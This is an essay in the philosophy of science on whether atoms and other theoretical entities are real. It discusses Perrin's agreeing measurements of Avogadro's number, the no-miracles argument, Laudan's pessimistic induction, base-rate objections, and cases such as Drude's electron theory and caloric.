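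The helium measurement is perhaps the most persuasive, because it depends on counting atoms one at a time. Radium emits alpha particles, which are helium atoms that have lost their electrons. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger built a device in which each particle made a needle jerk, and found that a gram of radium by itself emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ particles a second. Rutherford and Bertram Boltwood collected the helium that radium produces, which comes to 0.039 cubic centimetres a year per gram. A year has 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, and a mole of gas occupies 22,400 cubic centimetres under standard conditions, so

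N = 3.4 × 10¹⁰ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 22,400 / 0.039 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³

A similar experiment with polonium gave 6.5 × 10²³. Neither calculation uses Einstein's formula or anything else about Brownian motion.

In 1909, before the full table was available, Ostwald announced that he now accepted atoms. He cited experiments that counted electrically charged particles in gases and the agreement between Brownian motion and the kinetic theory. Mach still disagreed in 1910, when he told the physicist Max Planck that if belief in atoms was essential to physics, he would rather not count as a physicist. He never accepted atoms in print, though there is a story that he gave in after seeing the flashes that alpha particles make on a screen.

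Poincaré also came to speak of atoms as real, but Ivanova (2013) argues in *Did Perrin's experiments convert Poincaré to Scientific Realism?* that he did not become a scientific realist. On her reading, he accepted the atom in his 1912 paper but argued against treating anything as fundamental. So the conversion of famous sceptics is weaker evidence for scientific realism than it looks, since a scientist can say "atoms exist" without accepting the philosophical claims that realists add.

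### Would the measurements agree if there were no atoms?

Philosophers who discuss Perrin usually say that such close agreement would be an incredible coincidence if molecules did not exist. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, complains that they rarely say much more about why the argument works.

Wesley Salmon's version, published in 1984, relies on the idea of a common cause. Suppose that two students hand in identical essays, and neither copied from the other. The natural conclusion is that both copied from a third source. In terms of probability, two results A and B occur together more often than chance would allow, and a common cause C explains this if, once we take C into account, neither result tells us anything further about the other:

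P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Experiments with resin grains and with radium both gave values near 6 or 7 × 10²³ for N, the number of molecules in a mole. If a mole really contains about that many, a competent experimenter should get both results, and their agreement needs no other explanation.

The comparison with the essays is not exact, because a common cause is normally an earlier event that led to both effects, and no single event connects a drop of water in Paris with a sample of radium in Manchester. Their connection is what they are made of. Van Fraassen has also objected that some correlations in quantum physics have no common cause of the usual kind, so scientists can't assume that every correlation has one. The principle therefore has exceptions, but they don't make coincidence a good explanation of Perrin's table.

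Psillos defends Perrin with a different argument, which does not need a general principle about causes. He compares how likely the agreement is if molecules exist with how likely it is if they do not. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(agreement | molecules) / P(agreement | no molecules)

Suppose a cautious physicist in 1905 gives molecules a one in five chance of existing, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks the agreement is a thousand times more likely if they exist than if they don't. The odds become 1,000 to 4, a probability of 99.6%. Someone who began by thinking molecules almost impossible could remain doubtful. Psillos thinks Perrin was entitled to reasonable starting odds because earlier work on Brownian motion had ruled out vibration, currents and other causes outside the liquid.

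A critic should therefore attack the second probability. "No molecules" covers many theories, and one that nobody has thought of might imply the same thirteen numbers. Kyle Stanford's general worry about unconceived theories applies here. But such a theory would have to connect the settling of resin, the colour of the sky and the helium from radium through one number, and presumably explain what it is a number of. It is hard to describe such a theory without including something very like molecules.

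Perrin considered an even more austere alternative, which was to eliminate N. All thirteen of his equations contain it, so eliminating it leaves twelve equations that mention only things people can observe. One of them would let a physicist use the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace to predict how fast resin grains spread through water. Perrin accepted that this was possible, but he compared it to cutting the roots of a plant. As with Craig's method, the resulting theory keeps the predictions but loses the reason for expecting them to be true. Someone who knew only the twelve equations would have no reason to think that a fourteenth kind of experiment would agree with the rest.

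Smith and Seth (2020), in *Brownian motion and molecular reality*, conclude after a close study that Perrin's own experiments gave little access to the molecular realm. Perrin measured the average energy of motion of resin grains, and to get N he assumed that molecules of the surrounding water have the same average energy. Smith and Seth add that this assumption became more doubtful between 1908 and 1913, when measurements based on alpha particles, ionisation and black-body radiation gave significantly lower values for the molecular quantities.

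In Perrin's table, his experiments with grains mostly gave values of Avogadro's number near 6.9 × 10²³, while two of the radioactive methods and the black-body method gave between 6.2 and 6.4 × 10²³. In 1913 the American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge on oil drops and used it to calculate a value of about 6.06 × 10²³, very close to the modern figure.

Smith and Seth are right that the grains alone don't establish anything about molecules. But the assumption that grains and molecules have the same average energy could be tested. If grains had ten times the average energy of molecules, the value of N from the grains would have been ten times too small and would have disagreed badly with the count of helium atoms. The gap of about 10% meant either that grains have about 10% less energy than molecules or that someone had made a measurement error, and it turned out to be a measurement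 error.

Perrin also had evidence from particles between the two sizes. Einstein had applied his theory to sugar dissolved in water, and calculated in 1905 that N was about 4 × 10²³. His calculation used a formula for how much suspended spheres thicken a liquid. When Jacques Bancelin tested this with resin grains in Perrin's laboratory, the liquid thickened more than the formula predicted. Einstein then found a mistake in his calculation, and correcting it raised the value from sugar to 6.5 × 10²³. Although it is reasonable to be wary when a theorist finds an error only after a disagreement, Einstein had no freedom to choose the value he wanted, because the measurement that exposed the error was of the liquid's thickness and the correction was to the mathematics.

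Smith and Seth's chapter *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory* examines what the findings imply without the assumption of equal energies. Grains in water thin out with height, as a gas does, and spread like a dissolved substance. These parallels are striking even to someone who draws no conclusion about molecules. Smith and Seth still regard Perrin's work as an exemplary use of theory to measure something inaccessible.

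### Did Perrin prove that atoms exist or make them measurable?

Van Fraassen thinks Perrin gave scientists the *empirical grounding* they wanted for atomic theory. A theory is empirically grounded if experiments can fix the value of every important quantity in it, and if different experiments give the same value. He thinks philosophers misunderstand Perrin's achievement when they say that scientists wanted to know whether atoms exist and that Perrin proved it.

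He illustrates this with Newton. Followers of Descartes complained that mass and force were mysterious, since people only ever measure lengths and times. The Newtonians' answer was to show how to measure mass. If two weights hang from a string over a pulley, the heavier one falls with an acceleration of

g(M − m) / (M + m)

so timing the fall gives the ratio of the two masses. The calculation uses Newton's laws, so it would not convince anybody who rejected them. But it is not an empty exercise, because a different method of measuring the same masses could give a different answer, and then the theory would be in trouble.

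Seen this way, atomists spent the nineteenth century trying to ground their theory. Dalton's atomic weights depended on guesses about formulas, Avogadro and others added hypotheses that made the weights calculable, and Dumas lost patience when the calculations conflicted. Perrin completed the grounding by determining Avogadro's number, N, from which the mass of a molecule and several other quantities follow. His success ended any serious prospect of a physics without atoms, and van Fraassen thinks an empiricist can welcome this without believing in atoms. Van Fraassen finds it strange to treat Perrin's work as evidence that molecules exist, because Perrin assumed from the start that they did and modelled them as hard elastic balls, a model physicists already knew was wrong.

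Much of this is convincing as history. It explains why chemists cared so much about conflicting atomic weights, and why Dumas's outburst was not a philosophical objection to hidden things. Perrin's account of his purpose is harder to reconcile with it. In *Atoms* he calls the molecular explanation of Brownian motion "a hypothesis only", and says he was looking for experiments that could be used to attack or defend the kinetic theory. He ends by giving the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". His meaning is fairly clear, even allowing for van Fraassen's warning against reading philosophers' distinctions into a scientist's words.

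A better answer to the point about hard elastic balls is Chen and Hricko's argument that Perrin's work justified only the minimal belief that atoms and molecules are real, discrete particles too small to observe. His main result was a count, which could be correct even if he was wrong about what the particles were like inside. Perrin was aware of this, and wrote that atoms were no longer the eternal, indivisible units of the original theory and that physicists were beginning to find whole new worlds inside them.

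Psillos's argument also holds on van Fraassen's reading. Even if Perrin only wanted to give N a measurable value, we can still ask why the values agreed. Realists answer that there really are about that many molecules in a mole. A constructive empiricist can consistently accept the theory and decline to answer, but that gives us no reason to think the realist's explanation is wrong.

Empirical grounding gives the sceptic a more precise way to describe the difference between atoms and phlogiston than explanatory power does. Phlogiston's supporters never found a set of measurements that determined its weight and agreed with one another. A sceptic can therefore say that the atom is a well-grounded posit and phlogiston a badly grounded one, without saying whether atoms exist. That claim would still be true if they do.

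### Why belief came gradually

Some people had good reason to believe in atoms before Perrin's microscope observations. Gardner (1979), in *Realism and Instrumentalism in 19th-Century Atomism*, argues that scientists moved gradually from using atomic theory as a convenient device to accepting it as true. He gives four reasons: the theory predicted more, scientists had tested more of its hypotheses, they could determine more of its quantities, and they had resolved doubts about whether its basic concepts were acceptable in an explanation.

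The third of these is close to van Fraassen's grounding, but Gardner treats it as a reason to believe the theory. It also explains why a reasonable chemist could be sceptical about atoms in 1840 but not in 1910. In 1840 the weight chemists assigned to an atom depended on which formula for water they preferred, but by 1910 several laboratories had measured it.

In the online essay *Were atoms real?*, Salamon explains the change differently, by asking what scientists in 1860 were trying to find out when they argued about whether atoms were real. She notes that every theory comes with conventions about how to use it. We can use a map to work out the distance from New York to Toronto, but not to conclude that Canada is pink. People call something a "useful device" when it gives correct predictions only within narrow limits. She suggests that asking whether it is real means, at least in part,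 asking whether its predictions will stay correct when people use it more freely.

In 1860 chemists mainly used atoms to predict combining weights. Fifty years later, physicists were using them to predict the charge on an oil drop. The ether, by contrast, was useful for explaining the wave behaviour of light but failed when physicists used it to predict how the Earth's motion would affect the measured speed of light. Phlogiston likewise worked as an explanation of smelting but failed when chemists used it to explain changes in weight.

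This is a good account of what evidence scientists look for, and it lets them argue about reality without doing metaphysics. It is less good as a definition of reality, because atoms did not become real between 1860 and 1910 as chemists found more uses for them, and something could exist yet help us predict very little. Salamon doesn't claim otherwise, since she says only that this is one question behind the scientists' debate. If a posit keeps working far outside its first use, the obvious explanation is that it exists. Its range of uses is then evidence that it is real, rather than what makes it real.

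Penelope Maddy (2020), in *On the question of realism*, argues against Quine's view that we should believe in whatever our best scientific theory needs. Atoms were already part of the best theory before Perrin, yet many scientists reasonably waited for more evidence. Some parts of good theories are also deliberate idealisations, as when engineers treat water as perfectly continuous. Maddy concludes that a place in the best theory is not enough to establish that something exists, and that scientists need evidence for the particular entity. For atoms, she says, they now have better evidence than Perrin's, from cloud chambers, electron microscopes and other instruments.

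Perrin's book already discussed C. T. R. Wilson's cloud chamber, in which an alpha particle crossing moist air leaves a line of droplets that anyone can see and photograph. Most tracks are nearly straight, but a few bend sharply where the particle has hit the nucleus of an atom.

Later instruments can pick out individual atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to push 35 xenon atoms into the shape of the company's initials. Their work also bears on Ian Hacking's view that we should believe in the things we can use to produce effects. In 2018 the Oxford physicist David Nadlinger won a photography prize for a picture, taken with an ordinary digital camera, of a single strontium atom held between two electrodes and made to glow by a laser. In 2021 a team at Cornell University imaged a crystal with an electron microscope so sharply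 that most of the remaining blur came from the thermal motion of its atoms.

Van Fraassen can treat these pictures as he treats other microscope images, which he compares with rainbows. Maddy replies by asking what the remaining doubt is about. In 1900 Ostwald doubted that there was enough evidence for atoms, and more evidence resolved his doubt. Van Fraassen says that his dispute with realists is about the aim of science, not about whether unobservable things are real, and he does not claim to have found a flaw in the evidence for atoms. A sceptic who wants to give atoms the same status as phlogiston therefore needs an argument that van Fraassen does not offer.

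## Does success show that a theory's entities exist?

Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number agree so well that it would be very odd if molecules did not exist. Many realists argue similarly that scientific theories in general succeed because the things they describe exist.

### The no-miracles argument

The argument's name comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a ...". In *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, Pizzochero (2025) traces the idea to J. J. C. Smart, who argued in 1963 that the behaviour of cloud chambers is unsurprising if electrons exist and a "cosmic coincidence" if they don't. The argument has the following steps.

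1. The best scientific theories make many correct predictions, some of them use-novel.
2. If these theories are roughly true and their entities exist, that is what we should expect.
3. If the theories are badly wrong about what exists, their success is an enormous coincidence.
4. Nobody has a better explanation of the success than the rough truth of the theories.
5. If one explanation of a fact is good and clearly better than its rivals, it is probably correct.
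6. So the theories are probably roughly true, and their entities probably exist.

Philosophers call step 5 inference to the best explanation. People reason this way all the time, as when they infer from nibbled cheese that there is a mouse. But an instrumentalist may accept such inferences about mice, which anyone could see, and still reject them about atoms.

That makes the argument look circular. Realists and instrumentalists disagree about whether explaining the evidence is a reason to believe a theory about hidden things, yet the realist says we should believe realism because it explains the success of science. Laudan calls this "a monumental case of begging the question", because it can only persuade people who already trust such inferences. He adds that realism fails the realists' own test of use-novel prediction. Philosophers devised realism to explain the success of science, so that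 success doesn't count as a use-novel prediction, and he knows of no other prediction realism has made.

Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, defends a modest realism but agrees that the general argument from success fails, because "success" and "explanation" are too vague to support it. He thinks such an argument can work for a particular theory when scientists compare it with specific rivals and the rivals fail. This seems right, and Perrin's argument that molecules cause Brownian motion is a good example. A determined instrumentalist can reject that reasoning too, but is then rejecting the evidence for atoms as well as a philosopher's argument about science.

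Van Fraassen challenges step 4 with a Darwinian explanation of success. He argues that scientists discard theories that fail, so we should expect the surviving theories to succeed, just as we expect surviving animals to be good at staying alive. Jarrett Leplin replied that this explains why scientists hold successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. Similarly, if a club admits only tall people, its rule explains why its members are tall but not why any particular member is tall. Scientists also select theories by their past results, so selection does not explain why a theory later succeeds in kinds of experiment that nobody had tried when they chose it.

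### Twelve successful theories

Laudan's main reply to the no-miracles argument is historical. He thinks twelve discarded theories, including humoral medicine, met his fairly modest standard of success, which requires wide explanatory use and some confirmed predictions.

Later philosophers looked for false theories with more impressive predictions. Timothy Lyons published a list of them in 2002, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces. The last column below shows which of Laudan's twelve examples are also on Lyons's list.

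| Theory on Laudan's list | What it involved | On Lyons's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Crystalline spheres | transparent shells that carry the planets | no |
| Humoral medicine | a balance of four fluids | no |
| Effluvial theory of static electricity | an emission from rubbed bodies | no |
| Catastrophist geology | a worldwide flood | no |
| Phlogiston theory | a substance that escapes in burning | yes |
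| Caloric theory | a fluid that makes things hot | yes |
| Vibratory theory of heat | heat as vibration | no |
| Vital force theories | a special force in living things | no |
| Electromagnetic ether | a medium for electric and magnetic effects | yes |
| Optical ether | a medium for light waves | yes |
| Circular inertia | a natural tendency to keep moving in circles | no |
| Spontaneous generation | living things arising from lifeless matter | no |

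Laudan's best case is the optical ether. Augustin-Jean Fresnel developed a theory of light as waves in this medium. Siméon Denis Poisson showed that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. Waves passing the edge of the disc all travel the same distance to that point, so they arrive in step and reinforce one another. Poisson thought the prediction was absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it.

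Atomic theory had no comparable success at the time, and Laudan calls it "a dismal failure" beside the ether theories. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. So someone in the 1840s who judged by success would have wrongly believed in the ether and doubted atoms.

Laudan also points out that theories about real things often fail. Eighteenth-century atomism did so badly that most chemists dropped it. William Prout proposed that heavier atoms consist of hydrogen atoms, so their weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's is about 35.5. (Atomic nuclei do contain hydrogen nuclei, along with neutrons, and natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom.) Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years, until geologists heavily modified it.

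These failures show that the existence of a theory's entities doesn't by itself explain the theory's success. Perrin's results agreed because there are about 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole, not just because there are molecules. But the failures barely weaken the inference from success to existence. A positive result on a medical test can be informative even if the test misses half of the people who have the disease, provided that healthy people rarely test positive. For realists, a false positive is a successful theory about something that does not exist, and the ether theories are the clearest examples.

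### One counterexample or many

Philosophers usually present Laudan's argument as an induction, though Norton points out that Laudan never calls it one: most successful past theories turned out to be false, so most present ones will too. The idea is older than Laudan. Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that our descendants would regard some of our science much as we regard medieval scholasticism.

As an induction it has an awkward feature. To know that there is no caloric, a person has to trust modern physics, and the conclusion is that modern physics is probably false. Ruhmkorff (2014), in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, gives a version that avoids this by starting from the realist's own view:

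1. Assume that most currently accepted theories are true.
2. Then most past theories are false, because they differ significantly from current ones.
3. By induction, most current theories are false.
4. This contradicts the assumption, so the assumption is wrong.

Step 3 still needs a representative sample of theories. Laudan says that for every successful theory that referred to real things, he could find half a dozen that did not, but he introduces this ratio with "I daresay" and gives no count. It isn't obvious how to count theories, because Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley disagreed about what phlogiston was and where it went, so phlogiston could count as one discarded theory or three.

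Psillos's more basic objection, which Norton endorses, is that the induction leaves out the evidence for present theories. It would be absurd for a chemist to stop believing in oxygen because earlier chemists believed in phlogiston. Norton gives past failures a secondary role, as a reason to examine the present evidence carefully.

In some fields they deserve more weight than that. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, cites a review of 49 highly cited clinical studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later studies that were at least as good contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects for another 16%. We can reasonably expect something similar of new clinical studies, because researchers produce them in much the same way. It is much less clear what medieval astronomy and modern chemistry share that would justify the same expectation.

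Laudan can also be read as refuting the claim that success guarantees truth. A single successful theory about something unreal, such as the ether, is enough to refute that claim, but few realists make it. Norton compares scientific inference to the reasoning of a twenty-year-old American, who can expect to live about 20,319 more days. If she concludes each morning that she will not die that day, she will be wrong once, but that doesn't make the conclusion unreasonable on any given morning. If realists claim only that success makes truth probable, their critics need to show that successful theories are often about things that don't exist.

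### Raising the standard of success

Realists have tried to shorten Laudan's list by counting only mature sciences. Laudan objects that some of them define a mature science as one whose later theories preserve the earlier ones, which makes it trivially true that mature sciences keep their theories. He also notes that physics is mature if any science is, as Putnam said, yet nineteenth-century physicists believed in the ether.

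Requiring use-novel predictions is a better filter because there is an independent reason for it. It removes humoral medicine, whose correct predictions came from experience of how illnesses go. Only four of Laudan's twelve examples appear on Lyons's list, which gives a rough idea of which others pass. A realist who adds that eighteenth-century chemistry was immature can remove phlogiston and perhaps caloric, but the two ethers remain.

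But people looking for impressive predictions have also found new examples among false theories. Lyons lists thirteen theories, and Peter Vickers listed twenty in 2013. The examples vary greatly in strength. Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that Jupiter had thrown out Venus within human history, correctly said that Venus is hot, but a false theory could easily get one such vague prediction right by luck. Fresnel's bright spot is much harder to dismiss as luck. Psillos and others answer such cases by arguing that the parts of the theory responsible for the prediction were true and have survived.

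### How many theories are true to begin with?

Whether success is good evidence of truth also depends on how many of the theories that scientists might propose are true. Suppose that true theories always succeed and that one false theory in five succeeds by luck. If half of all candidates are true, a successful theory is probably true. If only one in a hundred is true, it is probably false, because there are so many more false theories to get lucky. In general,

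P(true | successful) = t / (t + f(1 − t))

where t is the proportion of candidates that are true and f is the chance that a false one succeeds. The table gives the results for 10,000 candidates.

| True candidates | Chance that a false theory succeeds | True successes | False successes | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 100 | 1,980 | 5% |
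| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 1 | 99% |

The proportion t is the base rate, and ignoring it is the base-rate fallacy. Peter Lewis accused the pessimists of this in 2001. Many false theories can succeed even if success is a good test of truth. In the second row, for example, a true theory is five times as likely to succeed as a false one, yet successful false theories outnumber successful true ones by about twenty to one.

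Colin Howson had already made the same charge against the no-miracles argument. Even if false theories rarely succeed, it doesn't follow that a successful theory is probably true. Psillos replied that people are sometimes right to ignore base rates. *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* examines the cases he relies on and finds his defence inadequate. It also concludes that treating the no-miracles argument as an inference to the best explanation would narrow that argument's audience and weaken the realists' answer to the pessimistic induction.

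Nobody knows the base rate for science as a whole, or even what should count as a candidate, which is a serious problem for the general argument. Realists should argue instead, as the last row of the table suggests, that success can outweigh a very low base rate if a false theory would achieve it only once in 10,000 tries. Getting the same value for Avogadro's number from resin grains and radium may be that demanding, but explaining the known symptoms of a fever is far easier.

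### Random samples and the growth of science

Some realists have tried to replace Laudan's hand-picked examples with statistics. In *The pessimistic induction*, Mizrahi (2013) collected 124 theories and chose 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned six, were still debating five and accepted the other 29. In a similar sample of 40 scientific laws, they had abandoned five.

Mizrahi later did the same for posits in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. He again drew 40 at random from 1,046 entries in modern dictionaries of chemistry and physics and a companion to the history of science. He classed 32 as accepted, five as debated and only three (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) as abandoned.

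The samples are random, but they come from the wrong population. A modern dictionary of chemistry mostly contains things chemists still believe in, and a dictionary from 1750 would have listed phlogiston as accepted. Many entries also overlap, with "ion", "ion pair", "radical ion", "ion atmosphere" and "counterions" each counted as a separate accepted posit. The classification is inconsistent too, since the multiverse is listed as debated in this sample and as current in another sample in the same paper. A fairer test would take successful theories at random from a reference work of 1850 and count how many of them scientists still accept.

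Fahrbach argues that Laudan's examples are too old to be representative. For 300 years the number of scientific articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years. From this he calculates that scientists have done at least 95% of all their work since 1915, and at least 80% since 1950. They abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, within the first 5% of the work. Physicists changed their theories of light several times, but the last change came before the 1930s. Most of the history of science has therefore been stable, if we measure it by the amount of work done rather than by years.

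However, scientists in the past could have cited the same statistic. If scientific work doubled every 20 years, it doubled four times between 1820 and 1900. A physicist in 1900 could have said that about 94% of all scientific work had been done since 1820, and that the wave theory of light, with its ether, had held up very well over that period. Physicists gave up the ether soon afterwards.

The number of articles is also a poor measure of how severely scientists have tested a theory. Thousands of chemists who take atoms for granted while designing drugs may add less to the case for atoms than one experiment like Rutherford and Geiger's. Gerald Doppelt argues, more convincingly, that we should trust the best present theories because they have met standards of evidence that earlier theories could not. He may be right about many of them, but someone has to show it for each theory.

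### Theories nobody has thought of

Scientists often choose a theory by elimination. They test the explanations they can think of and believe the one that survives, which works only if the true explanation is among them. Kyle Stanford argued in a 2006 book that it often has not been among them. Chemists in 1770 could compare versions of the phlogiston theory with each other, but not with Lavoisier's oxygen theory, which he had not yet proposed. Charles Darwin thought that parts of the body shed tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass on the parents' features. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

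Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably also failing to think of serious rivals to their theories. He is worried about ordinary scientific theories that nobody has proposed yet, rather than the artificial rivals that philosophers can always invent to copy all of a theory's predictions.

Elay Shech replied that this conclusion requires past and present scientists to share a feature that makes them fail in the same way. He looked for one in their methods, their personal traits and the kinds of explanation they give, and found too much variety. This reply is not entirely convincing, because all scientists have limited imagination, whatever their methods.

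Stanford's argument is most worrying for entities whose main support is that nobody has thought of a better explanation. Nobody had weighed or counted Darwin's particles, so a rival theory only had to explain why children resemble their parents, whereas a rival to atoms would have to account for all the results in Perrin's table.

### Drude's metals: two errors that cancelled

Step 3 of the no-miracles argument treats coincidence as too unlikely to take seriously. Pizzochero describes a theory that succeeded by coincidence, in physics and with a number attached. Metals conduct both heat and electricity well. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that the ratio of the two conductivities at a given temperature is about the same in different metals. Ludvig Lorenz later showed that it is proportional to temperature, so that

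L = κ / (σT)

is roughly constant, where κ is the thermal conductivity, σ the electrical conductivity and T the absolute temperature. Its typical value is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ watt-ohms per square kelvin. At 0 °C it ranges from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ for sodium to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ for niobium.

Paul Drude explained this in 1900, three years after the discovery of the electron. He treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls that fly about freely and bounce off heavy, fixed ions. This gave him

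σ = ne²τ / m  and  κ = v²τc / 3

where n is the number of electrons per unit volume, e the charge of an electron, m its mass, τ the average time between collisions, v² the mean squared speed and c the heat capacity of the electrons per unit volume. Dividing one by the other removes τ:

L = mv²c / (3ne²T)

In an ordinary gas, mv² = 3kT and c = 3nk/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Putting these in gives

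L = (3/2)(k/e)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

This value is the same for every metal and temperature, and is about half the measured value. Drude had not used either conductivity to build his theory, so the prediction was use-novel. He also made a slip that doubled his answer to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. Pizzochero thinks the slip has no philosophical significance, but it made the theory look more accurate than it was.

Electrons in metals don't behave like Drude's gas. In 1928 Arnold Sommerfeld applied quantum theory, which allows at most two electrons in each energy level. The electrons therefore fill the levels up to a high energy E, which is roughly 100 times kT at room temperature. Those near the top move much faster than Drude thought, and only those few can take up heat. Compared with Drude's values, v² rises by a factor of (2/3)(E/kT), while c is multiplied by (π²/3)(kT/E), which makes it much smaller. The combined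 effect on L is

(2/3)(E/kT) × (π²/3)(kT/E) = 2π²/9 ≈ 2.2

which raises Drude's 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, the measured value. Drude had made two errors of about a hundredfold in opposite directions, and they almost cancelled. If he had corrected only the speed, his answer would have been about a hundred times too large. If he had corrected only the heat capacity, it would have been about a hundred times too small. Pizzochero concludes that making a false theory truer can make its predictions worse.

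The case is a counterexample to the claim that a use-novel prediction always comes from a roughly true description. It is less of a problem for belief in the entities, because electrons exist. Drude was also right that the same electrons carry both charge and heat, which is why the time between collisions drops out of the ratio. But his theory failed seriously on heat capacity. Dulong and Petit's rule already gives roughly the right value for solid metals. If each atom also supplied one of Drude's electrons, warming a metal by one degree would take half as much heat again as it does. Fahrbach counts a theory as successful only if it has no serious conflict with observation, so by that standard Drude's theory was not successful.

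Sommerfeld himself provided a harder case in 1916, when he derived a formula for the fine structure of hydrogen, the slight splitting of the lines in its spectrum. He assumed that electrons follow elliptical orbits and applied relativity to their motion. Paul Dirac's quantum theory, which has no such orbits, gave exactly the same formula in 1928. It traces the splitting partly to electron spin, which was unknown in 1916. Werner Heisenberg called Sommerfeld's success "a miracle". Several physicists have explained it as another cancellation of errors, although Vickers argues that Sommerfeld had enough of the right mathematical structure.

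A realist can reply that a few lucky theories don't matter, just as one student who cheats does not show that exam marks are worthless. Pizzochero answers that realists should look at individual theories, and Vickers adds that a very precise success is harder to dismiss. They are right that precision alone does not rule out luck. But Drude's errors cancelled only in the ratio of the conductivities, and they show up when one uses his electrons to calculate a metal's heat capacity. A sceptic who attributed the results in Perrin's table to luck would need a separate accident for each kind of experiment.

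## What is kept when a theory is replaced

Fresnel's ether does not exist, but his theory of light correctly predicted a bright spot in the shadow of a disc. Realists usually explain this success by saying that the theory was partly right and that the correct part produced the prediction. They disagree about whether that part was particular claims, the things the theory's words named, or its equations.

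### Caloric and the speed of sound

Psillos argues in *Scientific Realism* that evidence supports some claims in a theory more than others. He says realists should believe the claims that scientists needed to derive each successful prediction. A claim is needed if the prediction does not follow without it and no other reasonable claim available could replace it. His main example is caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier and many later physicists used to explain heat.

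One of the caloric theory's best results concerned the speed of sound. Newton had calculated it as

v = √(P/ρ)

where P is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. At 0 °C this gives 280 metres per second, but the true speed is about 331. Newton had assumed that air stays at the same temperature as sound passes through it. Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that a sound wave squeezes air too quickly for heat to escape. The air warms up and pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster:

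v = √(γP/ρ)

In Laplace's formula for the speed of sound, γ is the ratio of specific heats, which the kinetic theory of gases later predicted incorrectly. For air, γ is 1.4, which gives a speed of 331 metres per second. Laplace already knew the true speed, but experimenters could measure γ separately, so he could not adjust it to make the formula fit.

Laplace corrected Newton's calculation of the speed of sound by allowing for the warming of air when a sound wave compresses it. He explained this warming by caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. Air was thought to hold some caloric in a latent form that does not affect a thermometer, and to release it when compressed. Psillos argues that the calculation needs only the claim that sudden compression warms air, which is true whether heat is a fluid or a kind of motion. Latent caloric may have helped Laplace think of the correction, but the corrected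 speed does not depend on it.

Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of steam engines is a harder case for Psillos. Carnot thought that caloric drives an engine by passing from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, much as falling water drives a mill, and that the engine uses none of it up. He correctly concluded that the most work anyone can get from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever gas or vapour the engine contains. If the boiler is at 400 kelvin and the condenser at 300, an ideal engine gets 250 joules of work from every 1,000 joules of heat. But the condenser then receives only the remaining 750 joules, whereas Carnot's theory implies that it receives all 1,000.

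Psillos argues that Carnot was careful not to rely on the conservation of heat. Carnot wrote in the same work that the principle needed further tests, and in notes published after his death he suggested giving up the caloric theory. His proof that no engine can outperform an ideal one appeals to the impossibility of perpetual motion. Suppose an ideal engine gets 250 joules of work from 1,000 joules of heat, and a better engine could get 300. The better engine could use 250 joules of its work to run the ideal engine backwards, which would return 1,000 joules of heat to the boiler. The remaining 50 joules of work would be gained with no net loss of heat from the boiler.

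But the 50 joules of work come from nothing only if heat is conserved. If heat can turn into work, the better engine gives the condenser 700 joules and the reversed engine takes out 750, so the work comes from the extra 50 joules of heat drawn from the condenser. Conservation of energy allows this. The second law of thermodynamics forbids it, but Carnot did not have that law as a separate principle. His theorem survived, but its proof needed the second law as a new premise.

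In 1850, Rudolf Clausius revised Carnot's theory of heat engines to fit James Joule's experiments, which had shown that producing work uses up a proportional amount of heat. Clausius kept Carnot's claim that heat passes from hot to cold when an engine runs, but dropped the claim that none of the heat is used up. If an engine takes in 1,000 joules of heat, for example, 750 might pass to the condenser and 250 turn into work. Clausius sorted the theory's claims much as Psillos recommends, although he had Joule's results to guide him.

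### Could anyone have told at the time?

A realist wants to use this method on present theories, so it has to work before anyone knows what later scientists will keep. Kyle Stanford argues in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) that scientists have been bad at judging which parts of their theories are indispensable.

Lavoisier, Maxwell and the biologist August Weismann each considered something essential that their successors rejected. Lavoisier found it difficult to conceive of the effects of heat without "a real, material substance" that pushes the particles of bodies apart. Maxwell insisted that a material medium must hold energy as it travels between bodies. Weismann argued in 1892 that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material, since otherwise all the cells of the body would be alike. Biologists now think that nearly all the cells in a body carry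 the same genes, but that different kinds of cell use different ones.

Psillos replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that why a theory succeeded is a separate question from whether it was later replaced. In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for 531 arcseconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew that the law of attraction was responsible for this success long before Einstein explained the remaining 43 arcseconds. Einstein therefore made sure that his theory gave Newton's law as an approximation.

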